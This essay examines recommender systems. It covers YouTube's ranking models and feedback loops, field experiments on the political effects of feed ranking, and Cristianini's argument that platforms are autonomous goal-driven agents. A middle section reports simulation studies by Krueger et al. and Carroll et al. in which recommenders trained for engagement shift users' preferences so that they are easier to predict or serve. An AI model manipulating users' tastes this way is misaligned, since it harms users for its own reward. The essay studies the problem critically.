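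Zhang and colleagues improved the large model by having it predict some responses jointly. Suppose a user has a 20% chance of clicking on a video and a 10% chance of saving it. You can't tell from these two numbers how likely the user is to do both. People click on some videos without saving them because watching once is enough, but save others they've clicked on because they want to watch them again. When the engineers added ten joint predictions to the notification system, it sent 7.2% fewer notifications, yet the number of people using YouTube each day rose by 0.17%, and the share of users who turned notifications off fell by about 1%. Gains this small can matter on a site with billions of users, and they suggest that engineers had already tuned the system extensively.

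Some companies are now merging the stages. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, replaced separate candidate selection and ranking with one model, and watch time rose by 1.6%, as Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *OneRec*. At Yandex Music, a single model replaced more than 15 candidate generators and two ranking stages, and the number of active users rose by 1.41%, according to *Gryphon-v2* (2026).

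The models also use longer histories. The versions Instagram launched in 2025 took in 4,000 to 5,000 past events per user, and *SlimPer* (2026) reports variants that take in more than 10,000.

A recommender platform logs what people do with the items it shows them, and the log becomes training data. YouTube's systems generate billions of training examples a day, and Zhang and colleagues describe models that each use several weeks' worth. *TubiFM* (2026) describes a streaming service whose engineers retrain their ranking model daily on recent behaviour, so a film that many people abandon on Monday can drop in the rankings by Wednesday.

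### The feedback loop

Dana's choice of a video therefore changes the software, which changes what she and others can choose from next. A weather forecast is pure prediction, with no effect on the rain. But when the software predicts that Dana will like a video, it shows her that video, and she can only click on videos she sees.

A recommender system gets clicks only on what it shows, and this alone can make its mistakes last. Suppose two new videos are equally good, and on average one in ten viewers will click on either. The software shows each to 100 people. By luck, one gets 12 clicks and the other gets 8. If the software now always shows the video with the better record, the lucky one will probably settle near its true rate of 10%, which still beats 8%. The other stays at 8% because nobody sees it again. The data will seem to confirm that the software chose well, even though nobody's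 tastes have changed and the software has made no error on the data it has. To find out that the unlucky video was just as good, the software would have to show it to more people, at the risk of wasting their time.

Operators know about this problem. YouTube's predictions of how satisfied a user will be were biased towards familiar creators and topics. *Learning to Alleviate Familiarity Bias in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a correction, now in use, that adjusts the predictions according to how familiar the content is. In YouTube's tests, weakening the loop in this way led users to spend a larger share of their time on content that was new to them, while total watch time stayed the same or rose slightly.

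Even the people who can change a recommender's code can find it hard to predict what a change will do. *Breaking the Loop* (2026) describes six ways engineers at YouTube Music tried to get more new and unfamiliar music onto the app's home page. They intervened at different points, from the training data to the final choice of what to show. As the candidate generators, filters and other ranking models adapted to the changed recommendations, they sometimes amplified the intended effect and sometimes cancelled it. Demand from outside the app complicated matters further. If a new song takes off, the recommender may have helped, or people may have heard the song somewhere else.

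### Predicting a taste, serving it or changing it

Suppose Dana watches twice as many bicycle videos in June as she did in January. Maybe she would have liked them all along, and the software has become better at finding them. Maybe her tastes haven't changed, but the software now shows her mostly bicycle videos and leaves out gardening videos she would have enjoyed just as much. Or maybe she has come to like bicycles more because she has watched so many videos about them.

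These are different kinds of influence. Better prediction helps Dana find what she already wants. Selection changes what she watches, but she would return to the gardening videos if the site showed them again. A change in her preferences would stay with her, at least for a while, even on a different site. The log of her clicks can look the same in all three cases, because it records only what she chose from what the site showed her.

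To tell the cases apart, one would need to know what Dana would have chosen, or come to like, under another recommender. Researchers can experiment on real users or model how preferences change. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) distinguishes between borrowing such a model, for instance from research on how people's opinions change when they talk to one another, and learning it from data on users' behaviour. A borrowed model may have little to do with how people respond to a video feed, and a learned model is unlikely to predict the effect of a new recommender without data from several different ones.

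### Why an operator might gain from predictable users

A recommender could influence its users' preferences as a side effect of showing them things. A more worrying possibility is that ordinary training can reward it for doing so. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a system whose score depends on how well it predicts clicks. The score can rise because the system makes better predictions or because its users become easier to predict.

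Suppose half of a news site's readers read only about football, and the software predicts their clicks correctly 90% of the time. The other half read about many subjects, and the software predicts their clicks correctly 50% of the time, so its overall accuracy is 70%. If the second group gets bored and leaves, or stays but comes to care only about football, accuracy rises to 90% even though the software itself has not improved.

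An incentive of this kind can exist without having any effect. If engineers train the software only on the next click, it isn't rewarded for changing Dana in a way that leads to more clicks next month. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden, and they studied what would make software act on it. In one of their tests, a program repeatedly chooses between two moves, one of which loses half a point now but gains a full point in the next round. A program trained only on immediate reward should never choose that move, and with ordinary training the programs almost never did.

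The researchers then added a second layer of training, which ran many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Many programs now made the investment. Each program still trained for the same goal, immediate reward, but the copies that happened to invest did better over several rounds and so survived.

The same second layer had a similar effect on a simulated news site, where predictions became accurate sooner and readers' interests drifted faster and further. But Krueger and colleagues had built the drift into the simulation. Showing simulated readers an article always increased their interest in similar ones, and readers who disliked the top article became less likely to return. The experiment shows that a change in training can make software exploit such effects, if they exist, but not how strong they are in people. As a remedy, the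 researchers proposed repeatedly moving programs between copies of the environment so that none could benefit from the effects of its own earlier actions. This worked well in the simple tests but poorly on the simulated news site.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) apply the argument to systems that engineers deliberately train for long-term engagement. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because there is more content for them or because people who hold them respond more strongly. A system rewarded for a user's clicks over the coming months would then earn more reward by leading the user towards those tastes.

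Carroll and colleagues too tested this on simulated users, whose preferences were points on a circle. The users began near 130 degrees, but at some other places on the circle they would choose less randomly, which made more engagement possible. A recommender trained for long-term engagement shifted nearly all users' preferences to one such place. A short-sighted recommender, which considered only the next choice, did the same to a lesser degree. The long-term system scored higher on engagement, 7.49 points to 5.71. But when the researchers scored the choices by the preferences users had held at the start, the short-sighted system got 1.99 points and the long-term one −0.08, because the long-term system's users had learned to enjoy things they would originally have found worthless.

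Whether a change in users' preferences is bad depends on the case, since people who take up opera or chess also come to enjoy things they once found dull. Carroll and colleagues suggest comparing the result with how preferences would develop if the recommender showed items at random, a rough stand-in for having no recommender. They trained a long-term system that lost points for straying far from this baseline or from users' original preferences. It earned less engagement (5.28 points) and scored 6.21 points when judged by users' original preferences.

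In both papers, every result about software exploiting this incentive comes from simulation. Carroll and colleagues chose a set-up in which the system would act on the incentive, and they write that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice. The argument that the incentive exists doesn't depend on simulation. If a feed can change people's tastes, and some tastes produce more engagement, then a system that earns its reward over a long enough period gains by changing them. It is still unknown whether the effect on real people is large and regular enough for training to pick it up among the easier ways to raise engagement.

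Real platforms meet some of these conditions. YouTube uses reinforcement learning, though Zhang and colleagues don't say how far ahead its rewards extend. Operators also test new versions on some of their users and keep those that do well, which looks a lot like Krueger and colleagues' second layer of training. If one version made people's tastes easier to serve and another did not, operators would tend to keep the first, even if no engineer knew why it did better. But the tests are usually short. The one in *GoalRank* ran for at least 14 days and the one in *TubiFM* for a week. A change in taste that takes half a year to improve results would hardly show up in either.

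### What engagement ranking puts on the screen

Most field studies have focused on politics, where researchers have good survey questions and the answers clearly matter to the public. They show what engagement ranking selects and whether that selection affects what people think. None of the studies below measured whether feeds make people more predictable.

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the person about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

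The comparison with recent tweets matters because people choose whom to follow, and someone who follows angry accounts may have chosen an angry feed. The ranked tweets were angrier than the recent ones by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much the tweets typically varied), which is a moderate difference. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, both by 0.24 standard deviations, and they left readers feeling worse about that side.

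Users liked the ranked tweets slightly better overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18. Twitter's own tests had shown that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. So the ranking captured something that people respond to, but for political tweets it didn't match what they said they wanted.

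Milli and colleagues also tested an alternative feed, made up of the ten tweets each person most wanted from the roughly 20 collected for them. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Letting people choose for themselves might therefore make their feeds calmer but also more one-sided. This is a weak test of what a platform could do, because there were only about 20 tweets to pick from and half of them had been selected for engagement. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

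Operators can also ask users what they want. Instagram lets people state their interests in words, and *CLEAR* (2026) reports that 87% of a sample of the resulting recommendations were on topic, according to independent judgments. This measures how well the system followed the request, but not whether users were happier with the results.

Twitter had earlier run a much larger experiment, in which it gave some of about two million users a chronological feed. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) recounts that the ranking favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones, but that the researchers found no evidence that it amplified users from extreme groups. The experiment measured what appeared in people's feeds, not how the feeds affected their opinions, which is harder to determine.

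### Do feeds change people's minds?

During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, on several experiments with consenting users. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess et al., 2023) describes one experiment that replaced the usual ranking with a chronological feed. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. The researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes in surveys taken between two weeks and three months after the start.

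The other experiments, which removed reshared posts or reduced content from politically like-minded sources, also left attitudes unchanged, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*. Someone reading these results in 2023 could reasonably have concluded that feed ranking has little effect on what people believe.

Two later experiments on X, both run without the company's help, suggest that conclusion is too simple. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) noted in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that the Meta study had only switched the algorithm off. If a feed leads people to follow new accounts, and they keep following them, switching the algorithm off won't undo that effect. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned users to one or the other for about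 seven weeks, regardless of which they had used before, and 4,965 people completed the study.

Switching the algorithm on moved the political views of people who had been using the chronological feed to the right, by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of their answers about policy and current events. For example, 25% of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed with the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. A small sample can't explain this, because the group that started with the algorithm was about three times as large.

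The accounts that people followed may explain this result. The ranked feed promoted conservative posts and demoted those of traditional news media. Of the people who switched to it, 11.7% followed conservative accounts at the end of the study, compared with 8% of those who hadn't switched. People whom the researchers took off the ranked feed did not unfollow these accounts. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, so it still carried part of the algorithm's earlier influence.

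This is the closest that any of these experiments comes to showing a lasting change in the user. But the people on the chronological feed were the 24% who had turned down X's default setting, and they may respond differently from everyone else. The shift to the right also isn't evidence for or against Carroll and colleagues' mechanism, since nobody checked whether people with more conservative views were easier to predict or more profitable to serve.

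*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), later published in revised form in *Science*, describes an experiment that changed people's exposure to one kind of content. The participants were 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X in the summer of 2024. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which identified political posts that expressed hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices or similar attitudes. These made up about a tenth of what people saw. After three days without changes, the extension moved such posts down some participants' feeds and added more of them to others' feeds for a week. Control groups kept their usual feeds.

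The researchers asked people to rate their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer of the hostile posts were 2.1 points warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 points colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues compare this to about three years of change in American attitudes, which makes it sound larger than two points in 100. The estimate is also quite uncertain, since the true effect of reducing the posts could plausibly be anything from 0.15 to 4 points. Moving the posts down also made people less angry and sad while scrolling, but the researchers found no effect on emotions in the survey after the experiment. Nobody knows how long the warmer feelings lasted.

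The reranking had no significant effect on how long people stayed or how often they liked and reposted. If a larger study confirmed this, an operator could reduce the hostility with little loss of engagement.

The results conflict most directly on feelings towards the other party. Piccardi and colleagues changed these feelings in a week, whereas Gauthier and colleagues found no effect in seven weeks on the same platform, whether they switched the algorithm on or off. Milli and colleagues found that ranked tweets made people feel worse about the other side, but they asked about those feelings right after each tweet.

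The results probably differ partly because the studies removed different amounts of hostile content. The extension removed about 91% of it from the upper part of people's feeds. A chronological feed removes what the ranking had added but keeps every post from accounts people follow, including insults. It can also change several things at once, as on Facebook, where people saw less incivility but more political and untrustworthy content. These changes may have had opposite effects that cancelled out. Piccardi and colleagues also excluded people with hardly any politics in their feeds, on whom such a change could have had little effect.

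The studies conflict less on policy views. Gauthier and colleagues' result for switching the algorithm off agrees with Meta's, and Meta's experiment had no group that switched it on. Facebook in 2020 and X in 2023 also had different owners and content. Nobody can say how much of the contrast comes from the platform without an experiment that switches ranking on for Facebook users who have never had it.

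All of these experiments also miss any effect that ranking has on what people post. They compare people whose feeds changed with people whose feeds did not, while the friends, writers and politicians they follow carry on as before. Milli and colleagues point out that ranking may affect what those people post. If users have learned that angry posts spread further, they may write more of them, and these posts will appear in chronological feeds too. The comparison would then understate the effect of ranking, because both groups would be reading posts written with the ranking in mind.

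## The argument that some social machines are autonomous agents

A recommender system and its users change one another, but that alone does not make them an agent, since a river and its banks do the same. Cristianini and colleagues therefore base their case for agency on definitions that draw on artificial intelligence, biology, economics and cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. These definitions concern how a system behaves and how its choices come about, and none of them requires consciousness or understanding.

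### The definitions and the argument

The definitions in the 2021 paper build on one another:

- An *agent* is any system that can choose among several actions on its environment, in the sense that at least one variable in the environment depends on the choice. Organisms, artefacts and organisations can all be agents.
- An agent is *autonomous* if its internal processes and states determine its choices, and do so in a way that depends on its past and present interactions with the environment.
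- An agent is *heteronomous* if an external controller or process chooses its actions instead.
- A *goal-driven* agent is an autonomous agent whose behaviour one can model as choosing actions by their expected utility, meaning the value of the possible outcomes weighted by how likely they are. Its choices needn't be the best available, but on average they must do better than random ones at achieving some outcome. That outcome then counts as its goal.
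- An *intelligent* agent autonomously makes informed decisions in pursuit of goals. To be informed, it has to sense its environment and use what it senses in choosing.

A goal can mean getting as much of something as possible, or keeping something steady, as a body does with its temperature.

Cristianini and colleagues don't number the steps of their argument, but for YouTube it comes to this:

1. A recommender and its users form a single system.
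2. This system chooses among actions, such as showing one video or another, and something in its environment depends on the choice. It is therefore an agent.
3. Its internal states and its interactions so far determine what it chooses, and nobody outside it picks the videos. It is therefore autonomous.
4. Its choices do better than random ones at bringing about some outcome, such as long viewing times. It is therefore goal-driven.
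5. It uses information about its environment to make these choices.
6. A goal-driven agent that makes informed choices is intelligent.
7. A recommender together with its users is therefore an intelligent agent.

Step 6 only repeats a definition, so the argument depends on the five steps before it.

### From thermostats to Wikipedia

A thermostat switches the heating on or off according to the temperature, and keeps a room closer to the target than random switching would. Cristianini and colleagues use it as a simple example of an autonomous agent in their earlier draft. It also meets the other conditions, so calling YouTube an intelligent agent in this sense is a much weaker claim than it sounds.

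Somebody set the thermostat's target, of course. Cristianini and colleagues think a system can be autonomous without having chosen its own goal, and they compare it to the American eel. All these eels head for the Sargasso Sea, but each one chooses its movements according to its own situation. (They write that the eels do this every year. An adult eel actually makes the journey once, to spawn, which doesn't affect the point.)

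Here is how the definitions apply to eight examples. Cristianini and colleagues didn't classify Wikipedia in their 2021 paper, so its classification here is an extension of their definitions.

| System | What chooses the actions | Outcome it achieves better than chance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Its switch, in response to the temperature | A steady temperature | Intelligent agent |
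| Migrating eel | The eel, in response to its situation | Reaching the Sargasso Sea | Intelligent agent |
| Assembly line | Managers and engineers outside the line | Finished products | Heteronomous |
| Mechanical Turk | The company that posts the tasks | Completed tasks | Heteronomous |
| ESP game | The players and the server | Well-labelled pictures | Intelligent agent, but only just |
| eBay | The bidders and the auction rules | A buyer who will pay the most | Intelligent agent, but only just |
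| YouTube | The recommender and its viewers | Long viewing times | Intelligent agent |
| Wikipedia | The editors and bots | A usable encyclopaedia | Intelligent agent |

In the draft, Cristianini and colleagues write that the ESP game could easily be made autonomous, for instance by having it choose players and pictures so as to label as many photos as possible. In 2021 they present it as an autonomous machine without that addition. The original game only just meets the definition, because it responded to its own history, for instance through its taboo words.

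An eBay auction with honest bids does better than chance. It gives the bicycle to Ana, who values it at €100, whereas picking Ana, Ben or Carla at random would give it to someone who values it at €80 on average. But the auction "chooses" only by applying a fixed rule to the bids, much as a vending machine drops the chocolate bar whose button someone pressed.

In the draft, an excavator is heteronomous because it needs a driver, but an excavator plus its driver is autonomous. By the same reasoning, Mechanical Turk plus the company that posts the tasks is autonomous, and so is an assembly line plus its managers. Whether a machine is heteronomous therefore depends on whether the person giving the orders counts as part of it.

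### What changed between 2019 and 2021

In 2019, Cristianini and Scantamburlo counted a social machine as autonomous only if its participants could not determine the behaviour of the whole. The 2021 definition depends only on how the system's choices arise. Cristianini and colleagues think participants do lack that control, but their definition no longer requires it.

The change matters most for Wikipedia. Cristianini and Scantamburlo called it "a kind of hybrid case" because its editors continually debate and revise the rules that guide their behaviour. Under the 2021 definition, these revisions don't make Wikipedia less autonomous, because nobody outside it dictates the edits and what happens next depends on what editors and bots have done before. A committee that settles everything by majority vote also counts as autonomous under this definition, although its members together determine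 everything it does.

The definitions also differ on whether a recommender that spammers have taken over is autonomous. Cristianini and colleagues concede in the draft that a determined group can hijack a badly designed system, but they don't think this affects the theory. They are right under the 2021 definition, because the hijacked recommender still chooses through its internal states and past interactions, even though many of those interactions are now fake. But it would stop being autonomous under the 2019 condition once the spammers could determine what it does.

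The other verdicts stay the same. The thermostat and the eel have no participants, and single viewers or bidders can't determine what YouTube or eBay does as a whole. The assembly line shows why the older condition was a poor guide. Cristianini and Scantamburlo write at one point that a social machine can count as autonomous as long as its participants do local tasks without controlling it. Assembly line workers fit that description, so this condition alone would make the line autonomous. Cristianini and Scantamburlo classify it as non-autonomous because it can't react to a change in its environment without new instructions from outside, which is much closer to the 2021 test.

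### Where the system ends

The rest of the argument works just as well without step 1, the seemingly harmless step of treating the recommender and its users as one system. On its own, the software chooses among videos, draws on its past interactions and beats random choice at holding attention. When Cristianini and colleagues first define autonomy in the 2021 paper, one of their examples is software on a personalised video site.

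The case for counting YouTube's users as part of the agent is that the system's behaviour depends on what millions of them do, and that it couldn't make personal recommendations without them. But a thermostat's behaviour depends on the weather and a sailing boat can't work without wind, and nobody counts the weather as part of the thermostat or the wind as part of the boat. So the argument may show that there is an agent at YouTube without showing that the users are part of it. Deciding whether they are takes stricter tests of agency than these.

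Counting viewers as part of the system also makes it harder to say what the system acts on. When YouTube shows Dana a video, the system is then acting on one of its own parts. It still has an environment, which includes advertisers' sales and people who haven't yet joined the site, so step 2 still holds. But viewing time becomes a fact about the system's own parts, and maximising it looks more like regulating a body than hunting for prey. Alternatively, Dana could count as part of the system when her record helps to choose videos for others, and as part of its environment while she watches. Cristianini and colleagues don't settle this, though they write both that the system co-opts its users and that it steers them.

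Step 3, that nobody outside picks the videos, is true of nearly every individual recommendation, since no engineer considered whether Dana should see the wheel-building video tonight. It is less true of the rule behind the recommendations. Engineers choose the software's training goal, what it filters out and how much weight it gives each response, and changing one weight can put an insult above a holiday photo. Cristianini and colleagues distinguish setting a goal from giving instructions, but many cases fall between "maximise viewing time" and "show this video to everyone at noon". An operator who tells the software to favour new creators is partly setting a goal and partly giving an instruction.

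One could avoid this problem by counting the operator as part of the system, as with the excavator and its driver. But YouTube would then be an agent in the familiar way that any company is, and we would learn nothing new from the argument.

Later in the 2021 paper, Cristianini and colleagues use "autonomous" to mean that no other system, including its designer, controls the machine. This claim is stronger than their definition and doesn't follow from it. A sheepdog chooses its own movements but still comes back when the shepherd whistles. How far an operator can control a platform is a separate question.

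Step 5 gives the least trouble. The recommender records what people watch, and it uses the record to choose.

### Better than random

Step 4, that the system is goal-driven, depends on a comparison that one can write down. Let *P*(*o*) be the probability of an outcome *o* when the system chooses, and *R*(*o*) the probability of the same outcome when something chooses at random among the same actions. *U*(*o*) is the utility of the outcome, a number that is higher for outcomes closer to the supposed goal. The system does better than random at achieving the goal if

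Σ *P*(*o*) *U*(*o*) > Σ *R*(*o*) *U*(*o*)

where each sum covers all the possible outcomes.

An invented site has two videos, one about bicycle repair and one about sourdough. Half the visitors are cyclists, who watch 8 minutes of the bicycle video or 2 minutes of the sourdough video. The other half are bakers, who watch 2 minutes of the bicycle video or 6 minutes of the sourdough video. If the site picks videos at random, cyclists watch 5 minutes on average and bakers 4, or 4.5 overall. A recommender that picks the right video 80% of the time gets 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8 minutes from cyclists and 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2 from bakers, or 6 overall. If utility is minutes watched, the recommender does better than random choice.

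Two cruder programs, which show everybody the same video, make things more awkward:

| Program | Average minutes watched | Share of visitors shown sourdough |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.5 | 50% |
| Recommender, right 80% of the time | 6.0 | 50% |
| Always the bicycle video | 5.0 | 0% |
| Always the sourdough video | 4.0 | 100% |

The program that always shows the bicycle video gets more minutes of viewing than random choice would, even though it uses no information about the viewers. The program that always shows the sourdough video gets fewer minutes than random choice would, but it shows sourdough twice as often. If an observer may choose the utility after seeing what a program does, then the sourdough program also has a goal, which is to show people sourdough, and it achieves that goal very well.

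This trick works for almost any system. After observing what the system does, we can assign a utility of 1 to every outcome that is more likely than under random choice, and 0 to all the others. The left side of the inequality is then larger, unless every outcome has exactly the same probability as under random choice. Because nearly every system passes this test, the test gives us little information about YouTube.

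Cristianini and colleagues have a partial defence, because their definition allows only autonomous agents to be goal-driven. The sourdough program isn't autonomous, because its choices don't depend on any interaction with its visitors. But this condition doesn't help identify the goal of a system that meets it. YouTube presumably does better than random choice at keeping people watching, showing them adverts, sending data over the internet and keeping some of them up past midnight, so all four are its goals under the definition as it stands.

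### Torpedoes, clocks and marbles

The same difficulty came up long before recommender systems. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) wanted to make purpose a respectable scientific concept for machines as well as animals. The paper grew out of wartime work in which, according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Wiener and Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

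Rosenblueth and his co-authors called behaviour purposeful if one may interpret it as directed to a goal, a definition that Cristianini and colleagues quote. Rosenblueth's group defined a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. They denied that all machines are purposeful. A roulette wheel is built to have no purpose. A clock serves one, but its movement is not directed to any final condition, and a gun can be fired at random. But a torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful in itself.

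"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" uses the word "teleological" only for purposeful behaviour under negative feedback, in which an animal or machine corrects its movement as it goes, based on the remaining distance from the goal. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but not teleological, because it is too quick for the snake to correct.

Cristianini and colleagues use the two words interchangeably and don't require a final condition or correction along the way. This matters for YouTube's recommender, because "as much viewing time as possible" isn't a final condition. A thermostat fits the 1943 standard much better than the recommender, which may have more in common with the clock than with the torpedo. The recommender does contain negative feedback, since training reduces the gap between predicted and actual viewing, but this corrects the prediction, not the viewing time.

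Rosenblueth and colleagues knew that "may be interpreted" was a weak point. They admitted their definition was vague, and therefore "operationally largely meaningless", but thought the concept of purpose too useful to give up. They argued that people lifting a glass of water choose the purpose and not the sequence of muscle contractions, so at least some purposes are facts and not just interpretations.

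*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) defined behaviour as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings. The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) that a perfectly still object would then "behave" whenever things moved around it. He also objected that the 1943 paper defined a goal as a final state in which an object reaches a definite correlation with another object or event, but didn't define "correlation". In ordinary use, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation, and if any such relation will do, it is hard to think of a final state that couldn't be a goal. Taylor also doubted that one could identify the goal of a lifeless object without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

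The October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science* carried Taylor's criticism together with a reply and a rejoinder. Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, complained that Taylor objected to almost everything in their paper. In a passage quoted in *The Things We Do*, they imagine a car pursuing a man, guided by either a driver or a mechanism. If purpose is a matter of observable behaviour, the pursuit is equally purposeful in both cases.

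Taylor himself proposed that purposeful behaviour requires a desire for something and a belief that the behaviour will help to bring it about. He used both words very broadly. In his sense, someone who sits down on a chair believes that it will hold them, even if they haven't thought about it. On this view, YouTube would have to contain something that functions as a desire for long viewing times, as well as producing them. This is a stricter requirement than the one Cristianini and colleagues set.

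Later defenders of the behavioural approach tried to make it more precise. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, describes two standard signs of a goal, which the philosopher Ernest Nagel called plasticity and persistence. A system is plastic if it can reach the goal by different paths or from different starting points, and persistent if it adjusts when something would otherwise push it off course. For example, mammals keep their blood at about 90% water. If the figure rises or falls, the kidneys change how fast they remove water, and the muscles change how fast they release it.

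A marble in a bowl also meets this test, because it reaches the bottom from any starting point and goes back if someone nudges it. Nagel accepted that if everything of this kind counted as goal-directed, the concept would apply to practically all processes and become superfluous.

Bedau considers several conditions that might stop the marble from counting as goal-directed, and none of them works. One is that people take an interest in the goal, but then undiscovered organisms would have no goals, and taking an interest in a marble doesn't give it one. Another is that at least two independent forces restore the system. But a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath has two, gravity and magnetism, and it is no more goal-directed than an ordinary pendulum. Requiring the forces to be coordinated with each other would also exclude the kidneys and muscles, because each responds only to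 the blood. Bedau thinks these attempts fail because they define goals without reference to value, to what is good. On that view, one would have to ask for whom YouTube's long viewing times are good. They are obviously good for the operator, but not obviously good for the recommender and its viewers together.

Cristianini and colleagues explain choosing only as making a difference to the environment, so their definitions don't rule out that a marble chooses. A rolling marble makes a small difference to its environment, and where it rolls next depends on its own position and speed. If they mean something more by "choose", their definitions don't include it.

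### Goals in new conditions

A better answer is that a goal has to help predict what a system will do in conditions nobody has yet observed, so that the observer can't choose the utility afterwards. Cristianini has moved in this direction himself. The University of Bath announced a lecture of his on agents "capable of pursuing their goals in new situations". The 2019 paper also contains a hint of it, where Cristianini and Scantamburlo note that recommenders deal appropriately with products and users that didn't exist when the recommenders were built.

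Suppose someone deletes the sourdough video from the invented site and adds one about rye bread. The program that always showed sourdough now shows nothing. If its goal had been to get people to watch bread videos, it would have switched to rye. The recommender does start showing the rye video to bakers, after some trial and error reveals that they like it.

The same method can separate outcomes that normally go together. Viewing time and data sent both rise when people watch more, so either could be the recommender's goal. Suppose a change of format makes the sourdough video use ten times as much data per minute as the bicycle video. A cyclist shown the bicycle video watches 8 minutes and uses 8 units of data, while a cyclist shown the sourdough video watches 2 minutes and uses 20. An observer can predict in advance that a system pursuing data would start showing cyclists sourdough, while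 one pursuing viewing time would carry on as before, and then check which happens.

A marble in a bowl is harder to rule out as an agent. If someone tilts the bowl, the marble moves to the new lowest point, as it would if its goal were to be as low as possible. But gravity already predicts this, along with the marble's path and speed, so assuming a goal adds nothing to the prediction. Assuming a goal does help with a large recommender system. Nobody can work out by hand what its millions of learned numbers will do, but assuming it will show people whatever they are likely to watch for longest gives a decent forecast in seconds.

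This is probably the best available defence of step 4, but it makes having a goal a matter of degree. It also makes having a goal depend on who is predicting, since a being that could follow every number in the software could predict its behaviour without referring to goals. That is fairly close to the view that goals depend on human interests, which Bedau rejects. The two views differ because a forecast can turn out wrong no matter how much interest someone takes in it.

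There is decent evidence, such as Twitter's own tests of its ranked feed, that ranking holds attention in familiar conditions. Evidence that a platform keeps pursuing the same outcome once the old ways of achieving it stop working would support the argument much more strongly, but Cristianini and colleagues do not report a test of this.

### "The purpose of a system is what it does"

Cristianini and colleagues define the purpose of an autonomous agent as the net effect of its choices, following the cyberneticist Stafford Beer's maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does. In the draft, they conclude that one can't derive this purpose from the designer's intention.

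Cristianini and Scantamburlo apply Beer's maxim to American credit scores, which estimate the risk of lending someone money. Payment history counts for 35% of the score and the amount owed for another 30%. Designers introduced the scores to speed up banks' decisions. But people who want a loan now have a reason to pay their bills faster and borrow less, so the system also regulates how they behave. Cristianini and Scantamburlo argue that, by the maxim, regulating consumers is the system's purpose, whatever the designers intended.

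The maxim is a useful reminder to look at effects as well as mission statements. But credit scores still speed up banks' decisions and also do many other things, so "what it does" doesn't pick out one purpose. The writer Scott Alexander made a similar objection in a 2025 blog post, arguing that the maxim, taken literally, turns every failure and side effect into a purpose. A cancer hospital's purpose would be to cure only some of its patients, and the purpose of a city's buses would be to emit carbon dioxide.

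Defenders of the maxim replied that Beer never meant it so literally. They read it as a warning against excusing an organisation because of its good intentions when it has failed for years to act on them. If people released from a prison keep committing crimes, and those in charge know this and change nothing, it is fair to doubt that rehabilitation is their goal.

That is a sensible use of the maxim, but it doesn't help Cristianini and colleagues much. As a warning about stated aims, it doesn't show which of a system's many effects is the goal. Taken literally, it brings back the triviality problem, because every system does something. Asking what would happen in new conditions works better in Alexander's examples too. When a treatment stops working, the hospital's doctors look for another one, but if a city switched to electric buses, nobody would look for a new source of carbon dioxide.

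### Whose goal is it?

In the draft, Cristianini and colleagues distinguish three sets of goals on a video site. Users want entertainment, perhaps in as little time as possible, the designers may want to find relevant and beneficial videos, and the system maximises clicks. It also helps to distinguish the target that engineers write into the software, because it may not match what they want or what the system ends up doing.

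Suppose Dana's bicycle brakes squeak. One video explains the fix in 4 minutes, and another takes 12 to give the same advice. Dana wants good advice quickly, and the designers of the recommendation software want that for her too. They can't easily measure it, so they train the software on minutes watched. If people tend to sit through both videos, the software learns to recommend the longer one, which neither Dana nor the designers wanted.

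Cristianini and colleagues give two accounts of where a system's goal comes from. In discussing YouTube in the 2021 paper, they describe a goal set from outside, perhaps more traffic and advertising revenue. In their conclusions, they describe the system's goals as emergent, belonging to neither designers nor participants, and say they may drift as new participants join. The first account fits the brake videos well enough, because the outcome follows from the target the engineers chose. Supporting the second would require an outcome that the system keeps pursuing although nobody set it as a target.

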